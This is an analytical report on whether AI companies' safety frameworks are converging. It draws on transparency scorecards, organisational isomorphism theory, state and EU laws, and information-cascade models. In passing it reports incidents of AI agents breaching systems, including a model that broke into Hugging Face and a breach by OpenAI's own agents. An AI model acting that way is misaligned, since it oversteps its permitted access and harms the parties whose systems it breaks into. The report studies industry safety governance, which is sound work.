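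Nearly everyone neglected some of the same promises:

- No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.
- Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.
- Ten or eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper scores Palantir in two different ways, which also makes the average either 17% or 23%.

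Companies with very different total scores can have the same weakness. Meta scored 66.7% overall and Stability AI 36.7%, but neither got any points for protecting model weights.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the promises did not require companies to publish any. A year later, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protected their weights. They say this is partly because their scoring led some companies to make new disclosures. The two studies cover different sets of companies, but some of those that scored zero earlier probably had protections they had not disclosed.

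### Three editions of a transparency index

The transparency index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from their training data to how people use their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) took the latest drop to mean that AI companies had become less transparent, but the average covers a different set of companies each time.

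AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all three editions. All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. If the scores moved independently, with equal chances of rising and falling, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance that all six moved together in both years.

This is weaker evidence of common movement than it appears, because the test changed. In 2024, companies could submit reports containing information they had never published, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025, the researchers made many questions stricter. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Stricter questions can lower every company's score even if no company copied another or disclosed less.

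A more demanding scorecard does not explain why the companies' results diverged so much. Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Writer rose from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second among the six companies in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025.

Some of the decline was real, as at AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret, because the company wrote its own report in 2024 but left the researchers to find the information in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the others, although part of that gap may exist because secretive companies are less willing to write one.

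The 2025 edition also shows how closely companies resemble one another at a single point in time. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions. Given their totals of 35 and 46, they would match on about 51 by chance. That baseline is somewhat too low because some questions are easy for everyone, but the resemblance is still strong. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Meta, also a member, matched each of the other four scored members on fewer than 70 questions, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched each other on 88.

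### Reviewers, open models and disclosure

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published by the institute. Strict reviewers would lower every company's grades, but this would affect comparisons between editions less if they were equally strict each time. Outsiders cannot check whether they were, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

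The scorers are not fully independent of one another either. The institute takes its indicators and some of its evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. Agreement between these scorecards is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent ones would be.

Mistral, which came last in the institute's index, told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework. Meta published one and released the weights of Llama 4, whereas Mistral had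 promised one in Seoul and still had none. Not all scorecards favour closed models, either. In the 2025 transparency index, developers with open flagship models averaged 50 points and the others 35. Mistral scored 18 there, for a model whose weights it had not released.

All these scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights. A company can gain points by describing what it already does, or lose them by disclosing less. The institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it tested for a broad range of dangers, but that same summer OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

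## Organisational theory and field studies

The 2025 transparency index showed that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much the same information, though there is no known evidence that they coordinate. Sociologists have studied this kind of unplanned resemblance since the 1970s, often in schools, hospitals and governments. They use the term isomorphism for the process by which organisations in the same field become alike.

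### Three pressures to conform

The best-known account comes from DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, a reprint of a 1983 paper. They wanted to explain why organisations become more and more alike even though managers keep trying to change them. They thought the state and the professions had become more important causes than competition, which could also make organisations alike if the best design won. They described three kinds of pressure.

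Coercive pressure on an organisation comes from the other organisations it depends on and from society's expectations. The clearest example is a law, but a large customer or funder can have the same effect by attaching conditions to its money. This pressure should be strongest when an organisation relies on a single source for something vital, or deals constantly with the state.

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who are unsure which methods will work or what they are meant to achieve tend to copy an organisation that looks successful. Organisations should come to resemble one another faster when there are fewer visible examples to copy.

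Normative pressure comes from the people an organisation employs. Professionals who had the same training, belong to the same associations and move between the same employers tend to agree on how a competent organisation behaves. DiMaggio and Powell expected this to matter most where employers choose staff by academic credentials and managers are active in trade bodies.

An organisation can adopt a practice under any of these pressures without evidence that the practice works. Ten companies with similar safety policies may therefore look like ten separate endorsements, even if most of them only followed a law, a leading company or a profession. Normative pressure is also easy to miss from dates and stated reasons, because companies whose staff think alike can make the same choice without reacting to each other.

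### Formal policy and daily practice

Organisations with similar policies may behave quite differently. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many of an organisation's departments, programmes and policies exist because outsiders expect them. These bring legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they help with the work.

Formal policies adopted to win outside support often get in the way of the work, since general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation could refuse to adopt them or admit that it does not follow them, but either way it would lose outside support. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually "decouple" instead, keeping the formal policy without making daily practice follow it. They make their goals vague, leave decisions to professionals and avoid measuring results.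 Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients, not to cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates. Decoupling need not be cynical, since staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan considered the good faith this involves "in no way fraudulent".

They expected decoupling to be most common where outsiders find it hard to judge results. A factory's customers soon learn whether its product works, but outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a school has educated its pupils. Judging AI safety is more like judging a school. If a year passes without a catastrophe, a company's safeguards may have worked, or perhaps nobody seriously tried to defeat them.

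The evidence of decoupling at AI companies is mixed. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face breach looks more like a mistake than an empty ceremony. Anthropic's yearly outside check fits the theory better, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, and Anthropic could pass even if those procedures did little to reduce risk. But Anthropic has since let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, whereas Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations would try to minimise inspection.

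Decoupling makes it harder to infer from published frameworks that companies' practices are moving together. Meyer and Rowan wrote that organisations in an industry tend to be similar in formal structure "but may show much diversity in actual practice". If that is true of AI companies, their decisions about particular models may be more independent than their frameworks suggest. This is only partly reassuring, because the companies may also differ in whether they follow their policies.

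### Cities, governments and the problem of telling causes apart

Tolbert and Zucker's *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983) is a classic test of why organisations adopt reforms. They studied how US cities adopted civil service procedures between 1880 and 1935. These procedures, such as competitive examinations, replaced the practice of giving public jobs to political supporters. The reform spread quickly in states that required their cities to adopt it and gradually in states that left the choice to each city.

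Among the cities that could choose, those that adopted the reform before 1915 seem to have done so to solve particular problems. Features such as a city's size and share of immigrants helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, but later they stopped predicting adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the reform had become something a proper city was expected to have.

That is a plausible reading of the later adoptions, but not the only one. Once the cities with the most to gain have adopted a reform, the remaining cities are more alike, so their features will be less useful for predicting which adopts next. Late adopters may also have seen that the reform worked elsewhere, in which case they were learning sensibly rather than just conforming. The difference between states that required the reform and states that did not is stronger evidence, at least for the effect of law.

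Safety frameworks have spread in a roughly similar way. The three companies that had frameworks before the Seoul summit were developing some of the most capable models, so they had an obvious use for a policy on dangerous ones. About a dozen companies are too few to repeat Tolbert and Zucker's test, and the Seoul deadline gave late adopters a reason to publish frameworks in addition to any wish to look respectable.

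Several pressures can also act at once. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, describes Eleanor Westney's study of Meiji-era Japan, which modelled its army, police and civil law on those of several European states. Foreign powers coerced Japan by making their recognition of its sovereignty depend on reform. But Japanese reformers also wanted to build a modern industrial state and chose models they found attractive. Copying also saved them some of the work of designing new institutions. Coercion and attraction led to the same reforms, so the timing of the reforms would not be enough to tell the causes apart.

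Researchers who face this ambiguity seem to prefer imitation as the explanation. Mizruchi and Fein's *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999) reviewed how articles in leading journals had used DiMaggio and Powell's theory. Those that tested it concentrated on mimetic pressure and paid much less attention to coercive and normative pressure. When an organisation adopted what its peers already had, researchers tended to call this imitation, although a common customer, law or profession might have had the same effect. Mizruchi and Fein linked the preference to intellectual fashion in a field that was neglecting power and coercion. Researchers studying AI companies could easily make the same mistake by treating every new framework as a copy of Anthropic's.

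### Imitation, shared advisers and staff

Conditions strongly favour imitation among AI companies, because nobody knows which safeguards will be enough for future models, and at first Anthropic's framework was the only one published. OpenAI's footnotes crediting Anthropic and Meta confirm that some copying took place.

But two frameworks can also resemble each other because both derive from a third document. In its newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI credits METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies, along with industry best practices. It also mentions ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

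METR has been unusually influential for a small evaluation group. It proposed the idea of a framework, compared the ones that companies wrote, and published a model text, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The example draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and secondarily on METR's own survey of what existing policies had in common, and anyone may copy it freely. Practices that several companies happened to share can thus become a template for the rest. METR cautions that the example may not represent its view of an ideal framework, and it is unclear whether any company has used it.

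The Frontier Model Forum is another channel for normative pressure. OpenAI lists it among the bodies whose feedback can inform OpenAI's risk assessments. In a post about its work in Europe, OpenAI also describes working through the forum, and with American and British government institutes, on shared safety research and clearer evaluation standards. Common standards make results easier to compare and may improve the weakest tests, but a flaw in a popular test could then mislead several companies at once.

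People also move between these organisations. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, once sat on OpenAI's board. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI before joining Anthropic in 2024.

DiMaggio and Powell would expect careers like these to spread a common idea of good practice, but they may also make two companies less alike if the most cautious people leave one for the other. Anthropic's founders and Leike left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction.

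### What the laws require

Coercive pressure was weak at first. Governments organised the White House and Seoul commitments but could not enforce them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including US medical device regulation, and rated AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. This is one analyst's rating, but it is plausible given how much each company decides for itself. Large customers can also exert coercive pressure, and not always towards caution. The Pentagon, for example, pressed AI suppliers to permit any lawful military use.

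Legislators have since turned parts of the voluntary system into law.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Minimum level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None, and the company may revise its framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
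| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | None, but someone outside the company must check |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks, give documents to regulators | A general duty to reduce risk, with limits that companies propose |

California's law sets some minimum standards for openness, but not for how dangerous a model may be. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change, so the law holds it only to its current commitments. These duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small.

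New York's law is similar. Its duties also start at $500 million in revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter, because it would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban after negotiations with the governor, Kathy Hochul, and followed California's law closely, so legislators seem to imitate one another too.

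Illinois went further on enforcement by becoming the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit should make decoupling harder because someone outside the company has to compare its practice with its policy, but it will not strengthen a lax policy.

The European rules come closest to setting a minimum level of safety. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are severe risks that could spread widely. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission has offered signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. When Anthropic announced that it intended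 to sign, it praised the Code's "flexible safety standards". However, according to the Code's text, in an online copy by Zacherl, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

One of the Code's measures, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), requires companies to base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they consider its systemic risks acceptable. The Code thus requires a limit on risk but lets each company propose what that limit should be. EU regulators have more power to object than California's do. The Code requires technical documentation that EU officials can review, as CIO Dive notes, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

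These laws make companies more likely to have frameworks and follow them. They do much less to stop several companies from loosening their frameworks in the same year, if each explains its changes and, in Europe, satisfies the regulator.

### Legal frameworks beside voluntary ones

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers SB 53 and the EU Code.

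OpenAI's document contains the clearest textual evidence of coercive pressure on any of these companies. It counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, the same figures as in California's law. Its definition of loss of control includes a list, also taken from that law, of acts that would be crimes if a human committed them: murder, assault, extortion and theft. OpenAI covers the same four kinds of risk that the EU Code tells companies to examine: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

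Other parts of the document come from OpenAI's own earlier policy. Its highest tier for cyber attacks closely follows the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons uses the same comparison with the tools of 2021. The law seems to have influenced OpenAI's list of risks more than its thresholds. The Preparedness Framework does not track harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand. Meyer and Rowan might say this category exists mainly because a regulator expects it. OpenAI may also be right that the danger depends on how people use a model, which is hard to test in advance.

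OpenAI and Anthropic describe the relationship between their documents in similar ways. OpenAI considers the Preparedness Framework its foundation and says its internal practices sometimes go beyond the law. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other rules, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be.

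Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models. The law did not prevent this, because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy and not in its compliance framework. Even if the two had been one document, Anthropic could have changed it by publishing the new text with its reasons.

Bloomberg Government reported in December that Anthropic's compliance plan covered nuclear risks and cyberattacks. The company removed both from its voluntary policy in February, so someone who read only that policy would overestimate how much Anthropic had stopped assessing.

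Having two documents also gives companies a reason to put their ambitious promises where no regulator can enforce them. That may be better than making them enforceable, since a company that faced a fine for missing an ambitious goal might never announce one. But the promises that matter most in an emergency, such as a promise to pause, may then be the easiest for a company to withdraw.

### Where the theory falls short

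Isomorphism means companies becoming more alike, which is different from moving in the same direction. If one company's strictness score falls from 80 to 60 out of 100 while another's rises from 20 to 40, they become much more alike by moving in opposite directions. If both scores instead fall by 15 points, the companies move together but are no more alike than before.

The scorecards provide a rough check on DiMaggio and Powell's theory. Among the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, most of the scores fell, but the gap between the highest and lowest overall scores grew from 1.69 points to 2.19, so the companies became less alike overall. The theory fits the documents themselves better, since they increasingly have the same parts.

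The theory also does not predict whether companies will become stricter or laxer. Imitation spreads whatever the admired company does, even if it weakens its commitments. Professional pressure depends on what safety staff believe, and many of them may come to think that a unilateral pause is pointless. Even a law can make companies laxer if they start to treat its requirements as all that anyone expects of them. Predicting the direction requires knowing which company the others admire, what the profession believes and what the regulator wants, and the theory takes all of these as given.

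Another common criticism is that the theory treats organisations as passive. This is less fair to Meyer and Rowan, who observed that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules, as car makers do when they try to influence the legal standards for cars. AI companies have done something similar. Anthropic has called for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as best practice does, and for a law against lying about compliance with a framework. SB 53 is close to this. It requires companies to have the kind of document that Anthropic introduced in 2023, and lets them set the thresholds. When a company complies with a law it helped to shape, it is hard to tell whether the company has conformed to the law or the law was written to fit what the company already did.

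Companies that do not conform are harder to explain. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Yet Meta published its own revised framework that month, so it kept the practice while rejecting the regulator's version. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published framework by mid-2026. They operate under different regulators and have weaker ties to the American and British organisations that developed the idea. That does not explain Mistral, which is European. However, Mistral may have written a framework privately, since the Code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce risk.

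Beckert argues that the pressures DiMaggio and Powell identified can keep organisations different as well as make them alike. A powerful outsider may not want conformity, or may lack the means to impose it. Established arrangements also tend to last because they give power to people who benefit from them. After the Second World War, the United States imposed democratic reforms on Germany and Japan, but later attempts to democratise Middle Eastern countries after military intervention failed despite a similar imbalance of power.

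This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a mechanism that can produce either result will fit almost any outcome. The theory is more useful if its predictions are stated in advance. If companies respond as Tolbert and Zucker's cities did, the laws taking effect in January 2027 should lead nearly all the companies they cover to adopt frameworks, whatever those companies think of them, while other companies adopt them more slowly. The frameworks should also become more alike in the topics they cover than in their thresholds, because the state laws specify the topics but let each company set its own thresholds.

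## Herding models and laboratory experiments

Sociologists expect uncertain managers to copy organisations that look successful. In the early 1990s, economists showed that such copying can be sensible for each person and still lead the whole group into the same mistake. They also described how people may copy to protect their reputations, because being wrong alone can do more damage than being wrong with everyone else.

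### How an information cascade begins

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modeled people who face the same decision one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what the earlier people chose, but not why. An information cascade begins when the earlier choices are such strong evidence that a person's best choice is the same whatever their own evidence is.

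Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar result independently and gave an example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone has a tip, the odds are 51 to 49 that A is better. Of 100 people, 99 then get a tip that B is better, but the one person with a tip for A happens to arrive first and picks A. The next person's tip for B cancels out the tip that the first choice revealed, so she goes by the original odds and also picks A. She would have picked A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

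The problem arises without anyone being careless or wanting to conform, because the second person has no reason to consider what the people behind her will learn from her choice. If she had followed her own tip, the third person would have chosen B, and so would everyone else.

### Five companies and one safeguard

Suppose five AI companies decide in turn whether a new kind of model needs a particular safeguard. Before any testing, the safeguard is equally likely to be necessary or unnecessary, and adopting it needlessly is as bad as omitting it when it is needed. Each company runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the safeguard is in fact necessary.

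The first company follows its own test result, so the second can infer that result from the first company's decision. If the second company's own result is the same, it makes the same choice. If the two results differ, they cancel out and the second company tosses a coin, the tie-breaking rule that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch used.

| First company's test | Second company's test | Probability | What they do |
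|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.49 | Both adopt the safeguard |
| Right | Wrong | 0.21 | The first adopts it, the second tosses a coin |
| Wrong | Right | 0.21 | The first skips it, the second tosses a coin |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.09 | Both skip it |

Both companies therefore adopt the safeguard with probability 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595, and both skip it with probability 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195. They make different choices with probability 0.21.

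If the first two agree, the third should copy them even if its own test disagrees. It knows the first company's result and knows that the second's was probably the same, and together these outweigh one test. The fourth company learns nothing from the third and faces the same decision, so a cascade has begun. If the first two disagree, their results must have differed, and the third company starts afresh. In a long enough sequence, the probability of ending in the wrong cascade is

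0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247,

or about 25%.

With only five companies, all of them skip the safeguard whenever the first two do, which is 19.5% of the time. The table compares this with two other ways of deciding, one where the companies cannot see each other's choices and one where they share all five test results and follow the majority.

| How the companies decide | All five are wrong | All five are right | Average company is wrong |
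|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.24% | 17% | 30% |
| In turn, seeing earlier choices | 19.5% | 59.5% | 27% |
| Together, sharing test results | 16% | 84% | 16% |

Watching one another makes the average company slightly more accurate, so each has good reason to do it. But it also makes all five about 80 times as likely to be wrong together. Sharing the evidence improves accuracy much more, though all five are still wrong together 16% of the time because they act on the same conclusion. An industry that wants good judgement and some protection from shared mistakes would have to share its evidence and still keep some variety in what companies do.

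The chance of ending in the wrong cascade depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule. It would fall from 25% to about 11% if undecided companies always adopted the safeguard, and rise to about 38% if they always skipped it. Real companies probably do not break ties at random. When undecided, they may well skip a safeguard that costs money and delays a release, although a company that fears a catastrophe should lean toward adopting it.

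The first company also has more influence if the others think it is slightly better informed. Suppose its test is right 71% of the time and theirs are right 70% of the time. The second company then never faces a tie and copies the first, as does everyone after it. All five now depend on one test and are wrong together 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and his co-authors call such a company a "fashion leader". They also suggest that the best-informed are likely to decide early, since they have least to gain from waiting, although the group might learn more if they went last. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions an old solution, in which the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

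### Why cascades break easily

A cascade never rests on much evidence. Someone who sees the first two companies adopt the safeguard can be about 75% sure that it is necessary, and seeing a hundred more copy them should not increase that confidence.

Suppose an outside laboratory then publishes a test that is as reliable as each company's own and indicates that the safeguard is unnecessary. Confidence in the safeguard falls to about 57%, and the next company goes back to following its own test. If the outside test were right 90% of the time, its result would outweigh both the cascade and any company's own test. Every later company would skip the safeguard, and so would the earlier ones if they could reconsider.

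This can happen in either direction. News of a security breach could make a whole industry adopt a safeguard it had wrongly ignored, and a reassuring but mistaken study could make it abandon one it needs. On average, though, news helps once a cascade has started. In one of the 1992 paper's calculations, each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, and the thousandth person is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. With an average of one public release of equally reliable evidence along the way, this rises to 0.86, and with ten releases it reaches 0.98. But evidence released before anyone has decided can do harm. If it is only slightly better than what each person already has, everyone follows it and nobody's own evidence is ever revealed.

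Even the suspicion that the right answer has changed can make a group reverse its behaviour. In an example from the 2021 survey, there is a 5% chance that the right answer changes after the first hundred people have chosen, but the group's behaviour reverses more than 9% of the time. In AI, the right answer may change often, because labs face the question of safeguards again with each new model.

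This fragility helps distinguish cascades from other kinds of conformity. When people conform because they fear punishment, or because a product is more useful if others have it too, their behaviour becomes harder to change as more people join in. If several AI companies kept a weak safeguard only because of a cascade, one credible piece of bad news about it should make them reconsider. If they kept it anyway, they probably had another reason.

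### Being wrong together

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, proposed a reason to copy that does not require the copier to learn anything. In their model, managers want employers to think they are good at their jobs. Some managers are able and others are not, but no manager knows which kind they are. Employers judge managers by their choices and the results.

The model's main assumption is that able managers tend to see the same evidence, while the others see only random noise. Some events surprise all able managers, so two managers who make the same mistake may both be able but unlucky. If only one of them is wrong, that manager looks incompetent. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, summarises the manager's motive as "share the blame".

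An invented example with two AI companies shows how strong this effect can be. Half of all companies are good at judging risk. The good ones all see the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. Outsiders assume that each company follows its own evidence, and they later find out whether the safeguard was necessary. This is what they should then conclude about the second company:

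| How the second company's decision turned out | Probability that it is good at judging risk |
|---|---|
| Right, and the first company was too | 64% |
| Wrong, and the first company was too | 53% |
| Right, but the first company was wrong | 47% |
| Wrong, but the first company was right | 20% |

The second company will have a better reputation if it is wrong along with the first company than if it is right alone. Suppose its evidence contradicts the first company's decision, so that each is equally likely to be right. If it copies the first company, outsiders will on average think there is a 58% chance that it is good at judging risk, compared with 33% if it follows its own evidence, so it copies. Outsiders who understand this will learn nothing from the two companies' agreement.

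Reputational herding usually does not require able managers to see related evidence, although Scharfstein and Stein thought their result depended on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed this in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original article. Even if able managers' mistakes are unrelated, each manager still wants to look right and so backs the likelier answer, which is often the one an earlier manager chose. In the two-company example without shared evidence, the second company copies the first if the first company's answer was even slightly more likely at the start, and is indifferent if the two answers were equally likely. Reputational herding should therefore be more common than the blame-sharing story alone suggests.

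*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which decision-makers with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own evidence more and can better survive a bad outcome. The study compared stock analysts who had won an award with runners-up of similar ability, and its results were broadly consistent with the theory. Earlier research predicted a different effect of reputation, so the effect is not settled.

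### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt ran the classic experiment in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They picked one of two urns at random. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark balls and one light ball. Six participants took turns looking privately at a ball drawn from the chosen urn and then guessing publicly which urn it was. They were paid if they guessed correctly. A single ball points to the correct urn two-thirds of the time, so it is nearly as reliable as the companies' tests in the example above. The earlier guesses were lopsided enough to make a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them.

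Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added versions with majority voting and with rewards for conformity, and again observed substantial cascades.

But people do not follow others as readily as the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010) pooled many such experiments and estimated that when participants would have done better to go against their own evidence, they did so only 44% of the time. The average participant followed the others only if doing so would be right at least 68% of the time, although anything above 50% should have been enough.

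In a comment on Weizsäcker's article *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, published under the same title, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found that he had overstated people's bias towards their own evidence. Weizsäcker had estimated from the data how reliable participants' evidence was, although the experimenters had told participants the true figures. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel used the true figures and a collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, most of which Weizsäcker had also used. They found that participants went against their own evidence in 60% of the cases where they should have, and that the average participant followed others once the chance that this was right reached 61%. When their own evidence was the better guide, participants followed it 92% of the time. Their mistakes also cost them fairly little, since they still earned 87% of what the best choices would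 have paid in cases where they should have followed others. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found hardly any bias towards people's own evidence.

A mild bias of this kind helps the group. A person who stubbornly follows private evidence reveals it to everyone who comes later, so a single lucky or unlucky result is less likely to start a cascade.

In a later, less reassuring experiment, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018, *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*) let some participants watch public guesses by others whose evidence was right two-thirds of the time. Some of those watching had better evidence, right 86% of the time. They should always have relied on it, because even a long run of identical guesses contained at most two people's worth of evidence. But when the public guesses against their evidence outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average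 participant followed the majority. These participants would have done better without seeing the guesses.

They seem to have treated each repeated guess as new evidence, though most were copies. If people at AI companies make the same mistake, the company with the best evidence of a danger might still give way to four rivals that had seen nothing wrong. The conformity would also be harder to break than the theory predicts, because people would become more confident as the majority grew. But the participants who watched the guesses split almost equally into good learners, people who conformed too much and people who relied too much on their own evidence.

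### How well the models fit AI companies

Some conditions at AI companies favour cascades. Evidence about future dangers is weak, and companies can easily see each other's published policies. Two matching decisions can start a cascade, so one can happen even with few companies.

The order of events fits herding models less well. The first three companies to publish frameworks did so months apart, so the later ones could read the earlier frameworks. The four that published in February 2025 could also have learned from those three, but they had little time to learn from one another's finished documents.

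In the basic model, people see choices but not the evidence behind them. AI companies publish test results, work together in the Frontier Model Forum and hire one another's staff, which should make cascades less likely by spreading evidence that would otherwise stay private. But the companies still keep some of it back, and a conversation may pass on a conclusion ("we don't think this needs extra security") without the reasons for it. Their evidence is also less independent the more it comes from the same tests and advisers. Devenow and Welch (1996) similarly point out that investors who all buy the same popular shares may be responding to related information they received at the same time, rather than herding.

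A framework also involves more than a yes-or-no decision. A company can set a threshold slightly higher or lower, and these small differences reveal what it believes. Cascades usually don't form when there is a full range of options, but a few intermediate options may not be enough to prevent them. The 2021 survey gives an example in which people's evidence is right 70% of the time and large errors are much worse than small ones. The first person follows the evidence when choosing between two extremes. If a middle option is added, the first person takes it whatever the evidence, and so does everyone else. By the same reasoning, if every AI company adopted a moderate safeguard, this might reveal almost nothing about what any of them had found.

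Companies can also revise their policies, as Anthropic has done many times, whereas people in the basic model choose once. Revision lets companies correct mistakes. But if OpenAI borrows a procedure from Anthropic and Anthropic later takes OpenAI's use of it as confirmation, both become more confident without either learning anything new.

The biggest difference is probably that AI companies gain or lose depending on what their rivals do. In Banerjee's example, the restaurant is just as good however many people choose it. A strict safeguard can put a company at a greater disadvantage if its competitors don't have one, so the company might copy their weaker safeguards even if it were certain its competitors were wrong. This strategic response can look exactly like a cascade from outside.

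The public record contains little that looks like a true cascade. OpenAI acknowledged borrowing from Anthropic and Meta, but it was mostly procedures and criteria. When OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026, it cited a breach by its own agents and its own evidence about Astra. A company in a cascade would have ignored such evidence unless it was strong enough to break the cascade. Anthropic gave up its main promise in February 2026 partly because its tests were inconclusive. Weak evidence makes a company more likely to follow others, but Anthropic was not obviously following anyone.

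Reputational herding is easier to imagine. Scorecards compare companies, and a safety team that has followed "industry best practices" has a ready defence if something goes wrong. Concern for reputation should also discourage a company from being the first to drop a prominent promise, yet Anthropic did so and drew the expected criticism. Its high safety scores may have made this easier, as *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* would suggest, but one case is weak evidence.

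### What internal records could reveal

Showing that a company herded requires knowing what it would have done without seeing the others. Experimenters can get close to this by asking participants. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) reports an experiment that measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices. This can separate people who would have ignored any private evidence from those who made the same choice but would have changed their minds if their evidence had been stronger.

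The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be a dated risk assessment from before a rival's announcement. If the company's staff had recommended a strict threshold, and the company then adopted the rival's looser one with no new test results, it probably did not reach that view independently. Earlier drafts of the framework and the staff's risk estimates from before and after they read the rival's document would also help.

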